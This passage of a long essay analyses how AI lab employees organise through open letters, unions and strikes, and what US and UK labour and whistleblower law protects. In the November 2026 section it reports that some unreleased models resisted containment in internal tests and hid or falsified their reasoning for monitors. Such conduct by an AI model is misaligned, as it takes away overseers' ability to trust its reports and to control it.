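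Employees may have more influence on management when they are choosing an employer. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, since it portrays his company as a good influence. But the mechanism is believable, because a company that is turned down has lost a recruit, while Google and OpenAI had lost nothing when the February letter arrived. It also avoids Olson's problem, because recruits lose nothing by explaining a choice they have already made.

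### What brings people to sign

Five conditions could explain why these letters attracted as many signatures as they did: a recent incident, low personal risk, verified anonymity, support from senior people and a narrow request. Four letters are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Letters that attract few signatures also tend to go unpublished, so one that met several of the conditions and still failed would probably remain unknown. Comparisons between companies and between letters still allow some rough judgements.

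The evidence most clearly supports the idea that employees act when they have little to lose. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed the February letter, and the press identified one person who left over the issue. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed the letter about Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Others may have left without giving a reason, but apparently at least a hundred times as many employees will sign a letter as will give up their jobs.

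Senior support seems to matter less than turnout for the July letter suggests. The signing rate was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed, and lowest at Google and DeepMind, which did not officially endorse the letter. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, which could also explain the difference.

In July, 199 people from Google and DeepMind signed a letter that several of their own executives supported. More than 600 Google employees had signed the April letter, which management opposed, and probably around 800 had signed the February one. Some of the gap exists because the earlier letters drew on a larger pool, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, has nearly 200,000 employees and the July organisers were looking for people at frontier AI labs. But Bloomberg described the April signatories as AI researchers, so the pool can't explain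 all of it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the number of signatories rose from nearly 100 in February to 350 in July. Google's staff have been protesting against military contracts since 2018, and they may care more about that subject than about the pace of research.

Anonymity probably matters most when management is hostile. According to Diop, roughly half of the first 450 signatories in February withheld their names. The option to sign anonymously therefore at most doubled the count directly, and it added less than that if some of those people would otherwise have signed openly. It may have added more signatures indirectly, by raising the total enough for more cautious people to join. Anonymous signatures have to be verified, because otherwise management could dismiss them as coming from outsiders. But even a verified anonymous signature tells a manager only that an employee is unhappy, not whether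 that employee is one of the few the company could not replace.

A narrow request seems to attract more support, though the evidence is mostly thezvi's reasoning and not a test. Google signatures fell from about 800 in February to about 600 in April, as the demand grew from a ban on two uses to a ban on all classified work. That is consistent with the idea, but losing in February may also have discouraged people. The drawback is that organisers learn little from a narrow request about what the signatories would do next. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the July signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, but Leo Gao of OpenAI signed with a comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

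An incident mainly helps staff with timing. All the 2026 letters came out within days of some event, but in February and April the event was a negotiation rather than a problem with a model. So staff don't need an accident to organise, but they do seem to need a moment when a decision is still open or when everyone is talking about the same thing.

### November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, worry inside the labs had grown well beyond what the July signatories expressed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people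 monitoring them. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders were out of touch with the danger.

Mills reported no petition, refusal of work or joint demand, although the staff had alarming evidence, recent incidents and many colleagues who agreed with them. This shows that concern alone does not lead people to act together.

The employees had not agreed on what to ask for. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and many of the employees who wanted to stop training would presumably agree. A letter demanding any one of these would have lost the supporters of the other two.

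Talking to a reporter in confidence is about as easy and safe as signing anonymously, but it does not show how many employees share a concern. An engineer who read the article learned that many colleagues were worried, but not whether that meant fifty people or two thousand, or whether any of them would sign something. The organisers had solved this problem in February with a public count.

The companies had also started making concessions before anyone organised to demand them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its pretraining delay and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Employees who might have signed a demand for caution could reasonably wait to see whether the companies meant it.

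## What the law and the state do in the United States

Most American employees work at will, which means that their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment gives them little protection at work because it restrains the government, not private companies. A researcher who wants protection therefore needs a statute that covers what they did, and American statutes cover some ways of objecting much better than others.

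The broadest law protecting collective action by employees is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which applies to most employees of private companies, with or without a union. Suppose ten researchers at a California lab jointly refuse to train a planned model because they think it is unsafe, and they lose their jobs. They may have a strong legal case or none at all, depending mostly on factors other than whether the model is unsafe.

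### Ten researchers who refuse to train a model

Section 7 of the Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the Act, broadened what it counts as acting together, according to OnLabor (2023), a labour law blog. Ten people who jointly refuse an order would meet any likely definition, but a researcher who refuses alone, without having spoken to colleagues, might not.

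The ten researchers' purpose makes it harder to say whether the law protects them. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not fire seven machinists for walking out of a freezing workshop, even though they had no union and had made no formal demand. But the machinists wanted heating for themselves, whereas the researchers are mostly afraid of what the model might do to other people.

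*Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) helps AI lab employees a little. Employees of a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution. The company objected that it controlled neither matter. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees because workers can try to "improve their lot as employees" through politics as well as by bargaining with their employer. But the Court added that some activity is too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected, and suggested that stopping work over a matter outside the employer's control might deserve less protection than handing out leaflets.

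The Pacing the Frontier signatories could probably pass this test, since they wrote to the government about automating their own work, AI research. California also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so a letter to Congress that employees write on their own time is fairly safe there.

The ten researchers are in a weaker position. In 2004 the board ruled against two nurses who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not for themselves or their colleagues. Researchers who say that a model may kill members of the public closely resemble those nurses. They could reply that it would kill employees too, but everyone shares that interest, and *Eastex* concerns their interests as employees. They would have a stronger case if they could truthfully complain that managers are making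 them work 90-hour weeks to meet a release date, or will blame them for failures they had no time to test for.

Employees can also lose legal protection because of what they say in public. In a 1953 case, technicians at a television station in North Carolina handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. The Supreme Court let the company fire them for disloyalty. Researchers who publicly call their employer's product dangerous run the same risk unless they tie the warning to a labour dispute.

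American law protects lab employees better if they stop all their work than if they stop only part of it. The National Labor Relations Board has held since at least 1950 that employees generally lose protection if they stay on the job but slow down or choose which tasks to do. A research strike closely fits that description. The undetectable version that organisers at DeepMind in London have considered would be just as unprotected in California.

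Strikers can lose their jobs even when the law protects their strike. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that a company may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands. Mackay lost the case because it had refused to take back five men who were active in the union, but companies have relied on the passage about replacements ever since. Replaced strikers legally remain employees and get priority for vacancies.

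Under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, so the company can't permanently replace them as strikers or accuse them of breaking a promise not to strike. In *Gateway Coal* (1974), which arose after foremen at a mine falsified airflow records, the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger as well as sincere fear. A lab's own record of a model escaping containment might be good evidence. But the danger has to exist at the place of employment, which limits the section's use to lab employees because the danger from a released model is mostly elsewhere.

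The Act excludes supervisors, so none of these protections cover them. A supervisor is someone who can hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, using independent judgement. Directing AI agents shouldn't count, because they are not employees. The courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make and carry out company policy. In the *Yeshiva* case (1980), the Supreme Court held that a university's professors were managers because they effectively ran its academic affairs, but it accepted that an engineer who leads a project team isn't necessarily a manager. A researcher who helps decide which models the company builds may well be a manager. Marks's impression is that more senior people tend to be more worried, which suggests that the exclusions cover some of the people most likely to act.

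The ten employees would be in the strongest legal position if none of them had subordinates and they walked out after the company had threatened to fire colleagues for complaining together about their hours. That threat would violate the National Labor Relations Act, and a company cannot permanently replace people who strike over an unfair labour practice. Employees in a safety dispute are therefore much better protected when they strike if management has already responded unlawfully to a more ordinary complaint.

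### What a union could bargain over

The ten employees might do better to form a union first, though it would probably have limited power over whether the company trains or releases a model. An employer must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but mostly not over the direction of the business. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company need not negotiate its decision to close part of its operations for economic reasons. Whether to train or release a model seems to be the same kind of decision. A union may raise it, but cannot lawfully press it to deadlock if the company declines to discuss it.

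A lab that replaced researchers with AI simply to save on labour costs would have to bargain over the decision, but it might not have to if it was changing what kind of business it runs. Many labs would have both motives.

A union could still make it safer for its members to object. It could bargain for protection from dismissal without good cause, for shares that keep vesting during a strike, or for help with visas. Each of these would lower the personal cost *c* in the inequality based on Olson's argument. The lab would have to negotiate over them in good faith, but it would not have to agree.

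Few American technology workers have tried to organise. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) puts union membership at 1.3% in professional and technical services, compared with 6% across the private sector. Andrias, a labour law professor at Columbia, blames the law more than the industry's culture. Employers can delay recognising a union for months or years through legal challenges, and the penalties for illegally firing organisers are negligible.

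### Google's dismissals and the wait for a ruling

Employees with a case under the Act must file a charge with the labour board instead of going straight to court. The board's lawyers then decide whether to prosecute the employer before an administrative judge. If the employees win, the board usually orders the company to take them back and pay lost wages, minus whatever they earned elsewhere in the meantime. If a rival hired a fired researcher within a week, the company would owe the researcher very little, except perhaps for lost shares.

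Google has twice dismissed staff who protested against a customer, and neither case has produced a ruling on whether such protests are protected. The board's lawyers prosecuted Google for dismissing employees who objected in 2019 to its work for US immigration authorities, and the trial was in its third week in September 2021 (Fortune, 2021). One of the fired employees had already settled privately. The others later settled on undisclosed terms, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Dave and Love. A lawyer for the workers said it was time for her clients to move on with their lives. They had to weigh that against the chance to reveal more about Project Vivian, Google's effort to suppress activism among its staff.

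In the second, larger case, Google employees protested on 16 April 2024 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The protests included sit-ins of nearly ten hours at offices in New York and California (Alba and Love, 2024). Police arrested at least nine people who would not leave. Google fired 28 employees almost immediately and about 20 more the following week, according to National Review. The usual total of about 50 comes from No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the protests, and Google declined to confirm it.

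The workers filed a complaint with the labour board on 29 April. They said about 50 people had been "fired or placed on administrative leave", according to AP's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*, so some of the 50 may not have been dismissed. They asked for reinstatement, back pay and a promise that Google would not retaliate against lawful protest, HR Dive reported. The docket page for NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a charge from the same date alleging retaliation for concerted activity. The page doesn't mention Nimbus, but the charge is very probably the one these workers filed, and the board still listed the case as open in May 2026.

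The delay alone would discourage most people from relying on the board. The protesters' case was also difficult because they had to connect a foreign government's use of cloud services to their own interests as employees, and some had occupied offices. In a 1939 case about a sit-down strike at a metal factory, the Supreme Court ruled that a company may fire people who seize its property. A ten-hour sit-in is much milder than that strike, but Google could use the occupation to defend the dismissals, and the board might then never decide whether the protest itself was protected. The arrests gave Google another argument and left those arrested with a criminal matter as well.

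Part of the delay came from the board rather than Google. After President Trump fired a member, the board went 345 days without enough members to decide cases, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two of Trump's nominees, which gave Republicans enough votes to undo earlier decisions, as Wiessner (2026) reported in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*. The law firm Foley (2026) put the new majority at 3 to 1. The broader 2023 definition of acting together is an obvious candidate for reversal, so the board may judge an action under a different reading of the Act from the one employees relied on when they planned it.

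### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes protect people who tell somebody about a danger. They generally do not protect people who stop work because of it.

For lab staff, the gap in these laws became obvious in 2024. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). People who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed, so colleagues couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

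In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

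California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets some of these demands. A developer of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The employee is protected even if the danger breaks no law. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

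The weakness in SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they apply only to "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the definition, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Someone in Jacob Coxon's old job, pretraining, might not qualify despite being well placed to notice a problem. Older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that is legal.

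The older law also contains the main exception to the rule about refusing work. A California employer may not punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the ten researchers could show that training the model would breach their company's published framework, they could argue that they had refused to break the law. A court might not accept this, and a company could protect itself by writing a vague framework. This argument is still probably stronger than one based on section 502, because it doesn't depend on where the danger is.

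No comparable federal protection exists. Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, or security failings that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Workers who faced retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay, a heavier penalty for the company than anything the labour board can order. The bill would not protect a refusal to work. In August 2026 it was still a proposal, and Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to expand it.

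Congress may weaken the state protections before it passes federal ones. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, also helped introduce the whistleblower bill. A Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive either draft, depending on the exact wording.

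Retaliation would be hard to prove even under better statutes. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. Her coworkers may become more cautious without such proof, even if the company is telling the truth.

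### Visas, shares and lawsuits

A company can also deter protest without breaking any of these laws. Dismissal ends the vesting of shares, and it can end a foreign employee's right to stay in the country. H-1B holders can stay for up to 60 days after a job ends, or until their authorised stay expires if that is sooner, whether they resign or are fired. If they find another employer in time, they can start work as soon as the new company files its petition, so the rule is less frightening for a sought-after researcher than for a recent graduate.

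An H-1B worker doesn't lose legal status merely by joining a strike, though many visa holders may not realise this. A company that sponsors a new H-1B worker must attest that there is no strike in the same occupation at the same workplace, so a lab could not use new H-1B hires there to replace striking researchers. A visa holder is therefore safer on strike than after a joint resignation, as long as the company doesn't find a lawful reason to dismiss them. A strike is probably the better choice for organisers who want visa holders to take part.

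Trade-secret law limits what protesters can reveal. A 2016 federal statute shields people who pass secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover giving test results to a journalist or to organisers at another lab. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of taking secrets after he accepted a job at OpenAI. That dispute was about competition, but a researcher who shows outsiders evidence of danger could face the same kind of claim.

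The government could also use visas to punish speech. In 2025 it revoked the visas of foreign students who had criticised Israel or American support for it. That September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that targeting foreign students and academics in this way violated the First Amendment. As Rahman reported, Anthropic has warned its staff that their visas could be targeted too. The warning could deter a visa holder from signing a letter, though it doesn't show that the government has acted against any lab employee.

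### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government punished a lab, though not its employees, for refusing military uses that many lab staff also opposed. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept similar wording in place of the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

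The government designed this label to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and had previously applied it only to foreign companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). It could have cancelled the contract and bought from another company. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

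Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. Within hours, staff of rival labs asked to file a brief supporting it. The brief had 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean of Google, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026). Two weeks later there were nearly 50, Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (2026). The signatories, who wrote in a personal capacity, argued that the designation would harm American competitiveness and "chill open deliberation in our field". They also gave their technical opinion that the best AI systems could not yet handle fully autonomous lethal targeting safely or reliably.

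The brief drew on what Belfield called expertise rather than on bargaining power, since nobody threatened to stop work and no employer had to concede anything. Signing still took some nerve, because the signatories were openly opposing a government that had just acted against a critic. Alex Irpan, one of the signatories, writes in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) that he considered possible repercussions for his career, though he did not expect many. He asked of career capital, "if you never spend it on things you believe in, what's the point?" He accepted that the government may choose its contracts but thought the designation went much too far.

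Far fewer people signed the brief than the nearly 1,000 who signed "We Will Not Be Divided". The organisers of the brief had little time, and a court does not need a thousand signatures, so the lower number does not necessarily show that others were afraid to sign.

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The staff brief may have helped, but nobody can say how much, because Microsoft, free speech groups and nearly two dozen former senior military officers and officials also filed briefs for Anthropic.

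On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but contractors can use Claude for everything else. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed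 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic's experience could either discourage or encourage employees elsewhere. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so a Google manager could tell protesting staff in April that giving in to them would be ruinous. That may be part of why Google signed. But Anthropic sued the government, won in one court and still had a record stock market listing in November, which shows that a company growing that fast could survive defying the Pentagon.

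The appeals court's reasoning may matter more to employees than the money. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could try to extend that argument from a company's terms to its staff. If researchers had publicly promised to stop maintaining a military system once the government crossed a red line, officials might call their employer an unreliable supplier. The company would then have a reason to discourage the promise even if its managers privately agreed with it.

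## What the law allows in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, a union can force an employer to negotiate with it if more staff vote for this than against it. Employees of Google DeepMind in London are trying to win such a vote, and would be the first at a leading AI lab to succeed. But the law would require Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, and the organisers mostly want to talk about weapons and surveillance.

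### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Unions were organising at Google's British offices before the company changed its policy on military work. *Google Workers*, a campaign page by the Communication Workers Union (CWU), traces employees' interest in unionising to layoffs in early 2023, when hundreds of them signed letters of concern. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, then launched a joint campaign for recognition across Google UK (Unite, 2024). By November 2025 they had a case before the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). They had not won recognition by May 2026, when Google said it recognised no union at Google UK or DeepMind.

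The DeepMind campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. In spring 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Carroll (2026), in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*, dates the vote to April, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it in early May. The union did not say in its announcement how many people had voted. Union members usually want their employer to recognise their union, so the result is poor evidence of what other staff think.

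On 5 May, a week after Google agreed its Pentagon deal, the two unions formally asked the company to recognise them. The staff behind the request wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports one researcher's view that staff could restore their leverage with a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on the board of Alphabet, its parent. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true in the sense that only union members had voted.

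DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering protests and research strikes, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. No research strike is known to have taken place since.

Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered to talk through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. The offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, before the unions could ask the committee to step in (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

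The unions applied to the committee on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report. The same day, the organisers emailed all UK staff, urging them to vote in a ballot they expected within months. They hope employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy the method. The ballot still had no date on 1 December, when Steinhorn described it as upcoming.

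Two organisers told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" about opposing the union since the researcher Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts. Liguori had published DeepMind's employment contract, which bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now considering amending those clauses, even for people who have already signed. One person's resignation may therefore win a concession, although it would cover what staff can say about military work and not the work itself.

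### How a union wins recognition

The unions have to show that their members make up at least 10% of the bargaining unit, which is the group of workers they would negotiate for. The Central Arbitration Committee can check this without telling the employer who has joined. Its *Validity decision* describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which the union supplied a list of members and a petition, the employer supplied a list of staff, and the committee arranged an independent comparison. Google cannot stall by withholding its staff list, because the committee will consider an application without it, according to the government's guide for employers, *When the union applies for statutory recognition*.

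If the application passes and the two sides agree on the bargaining unit, the committee normally orders a secret ballot. It can grant recognition without a ballot if most of the unit already belongs to the union. Until April 2026 a union had to win a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit, or 480 people in a unit of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40% rule, so the DeepMind unions could now win by 101 votes to 100. The organisers still hope that more than half the office will vote, presumably because Google could easily disregard a union that a tenth of its staff had chosen.

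This procedure removes much of the difficulty that Granovetter and Kuran describe, because nobody has to go first in public. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises signatories that only the committee or Acas will see their names, and employees afraid of a manager can vote in secret. The result is public, so everyone learns how many colleagues agreed with them. An open letter with verified anonymous signatures gives staff some of the same protection, but it doesn't show how many people disagree.

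Employers can still contest who belongs in the bargaining unit. The unions' proposed unit covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, although Steinhorn gives a figure of 1,200 for the London office. Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain. If the committee included all of them in the unit, the unions would need about 700 members to pass the 10% test instead of about 100, and would have to win over thousands of employees outside DeepMind. The committee tends to avoid splitting a company into small units, but it mainly considers whether a unit is compatible with effective management, and DeepMind is a fairly distinct part of Google.

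The CWU's technology branch had a dispute of this kind in October 2026 with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, over whether the union should represent managers among the foundation's British staff. The two sides could not agree, so the committee scheduled a hearing, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). At DeepMind, the question of whether to include managers would matter for senior researchers who run teams.

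The committee accepts most applications, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), and can do so quickly. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) in a case about security guards came 29 days after the union applied. At that pace, the committee would decide whether to accept the DeepMind application by mid-December. The later stages can take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year passed before the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. A union that loses a ballot generally can't apply again for the same workers for three years, so the DeepMind organisers have good reason not to hurry the vote.

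### Access to the workplace

Since the end of October 2026, unions have also had a right to ask for access, in person and through channels such as email, to workplaces where they are not recognised. If the employer refuses, the Central Arbitration Committee can impose terms. Unions may use this access to meet, recruit and organise workers, but not to organise a strike.

On 2 November, Google made an agreement under the new rules with a different union, Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists. The agreement lets Prospect recruit at Google's British offices, including King's Cross in London, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. The rules had begun only days earlier, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

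The agreement doesn't oblige Google to negotiate with Prospect. If Google recognised Prospect for DeepMind's staff before the committee accepted the other unions' application, that could block the application. The committee cannot normally accept an application that covers workers for whom the employer already recognises an independent union. Google has given no sign of planning this. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the law had changed and Prospect asked first.

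### What Google would have to discuss

Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues staff may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The company is largely right about what the law can compel. *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, the government's detailed guide, describes recognition as a right to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays". The unions' petition asked Google staff to support bargaining on the same three subjects.

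The two sides can agree to discuss anything else, so the unions could use the compulsory subjects to bargain for voluntary ones. Lab employees are already well paid, so those who care more about avoiding weapons work than about a bigger rise could offer to accept a smaller one in return for a right to refuse military projects. Google would have to meet them to discuss pay, and it might find the exchange cheap, but it could also decline.

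The right to refuse would also need careful wording. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 gives medical staff a similar right to refuse, on grounds of conscience, to take part in abortions. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided that this right covered only hands-on involvement, and that two Glasgow midwives could not refuse to supervise colleagues who took part. Most DeepMind researchers improve general models that an army may use later. A right to refuse military projects would not help them if it covered only people who adapt Gemini for a military customer.

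### A strike over military customers

A British union can lawfully call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but only in a trade dispute. Strikers usually break their employment contracts, and an employer could sue the union for encouraging them to do so. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union if it has won a ballot of its members, given notice and acted in a trade dispute. A trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to a list of subjects, including terms of employment, duties and discipline. The employer's choice of customers is not on the list, so a court would probably stop a strike called to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract.

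The closest precedent dates from 1977, when a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because its members opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term exempting its members from work on broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused.

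DeepMind staff already demand a personal right to refuse projects. They could argue that a strike for this right was about their duties, and two cases give that argument some support. In 1993 the Court of Appeal allowed teachers to boycott new school tests because the dispute was mainly about workload, although many teachers also thought the tests were bad for children. Ten years later the House of Lords allowed teachers to refuse to teach a disruptive pupil because the dispute was about what their job required.

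Other judges have been less accommodating. In 1982 Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union can't turn a quarrel unconnected with employment terms into a trade dispute merely by insisting that the employer write the union's demand into employment contracts. In 1983 the Court of Appeal stopped telephone engineers from refusing to connect a private competitor to British Telecom's network, because it thought they were mainly campaigning against the government's policy of opening the industry to competition.

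The organisers' publicity could therefore hurt them in court. They have attracted support by talking about Gaza and the Pentagon, and Google's lawyers would quote this as evidence that the dispute was mainly about those subjects. A union that wanted to strike lawfully would do better to campaign from the start on what its members must do at work, and to put only that on the ballot paper. Such a campaign would be duller and might recruit fewer people.

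A lawful research strike is easier to arrange in Britain than in the United States, where staff who stop only part of their work generally lose protection. British unions regularly call "action short of a strike", such as refusing overtime or particular tasks. The union has to give the employer ten days' notice and state the number and type of workers involved, but it doesn't have to name them. This would suit the DeepMind organisers, who need to announce a research strike without naming the strikers. Google could refuse to pay anyone it caught doing only part of the job. Union members who quietly held back ideas without an official ballot would be taking unofficial action, and could lose their jobs with no right to claim unfair dismissal.

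Employees who take part in a lawful, official strike have stronger protection. Since February 2026, employers may not dismiss them for it, however long the strike lasts. Previously, the protection ended after 12 weeks. Staff on Skilled Worker visas can also take part, because the immigration rules make an exception for unpaid absence during legally organised industrial action.

### Reporting danger, or refusing to add to it

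British whistleblower law covers more dangers than most American law does. It protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or threaten colleagues. Workers can tell their employer or an official regulator, though none of the listed regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, supervises the training of AI models. Going to a journalist is riskier, because the worker must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A contract cannot override these rules, so DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparagement could not lawfully prevent a protected report, though it could still discourage ordinary criticism.

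The Employment Rights Act 1996 might protect a refusal to work. It bars an employer from dismissing an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal applied this rule to a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and held that "other persons" included the public. A researcher who refused to release a model that had just helped a tester design a pathogen could make the same argument. The argument would be much harder to make about a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months, because the danger has to be imminent.

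### Whistleblowers under the EU's AI Act

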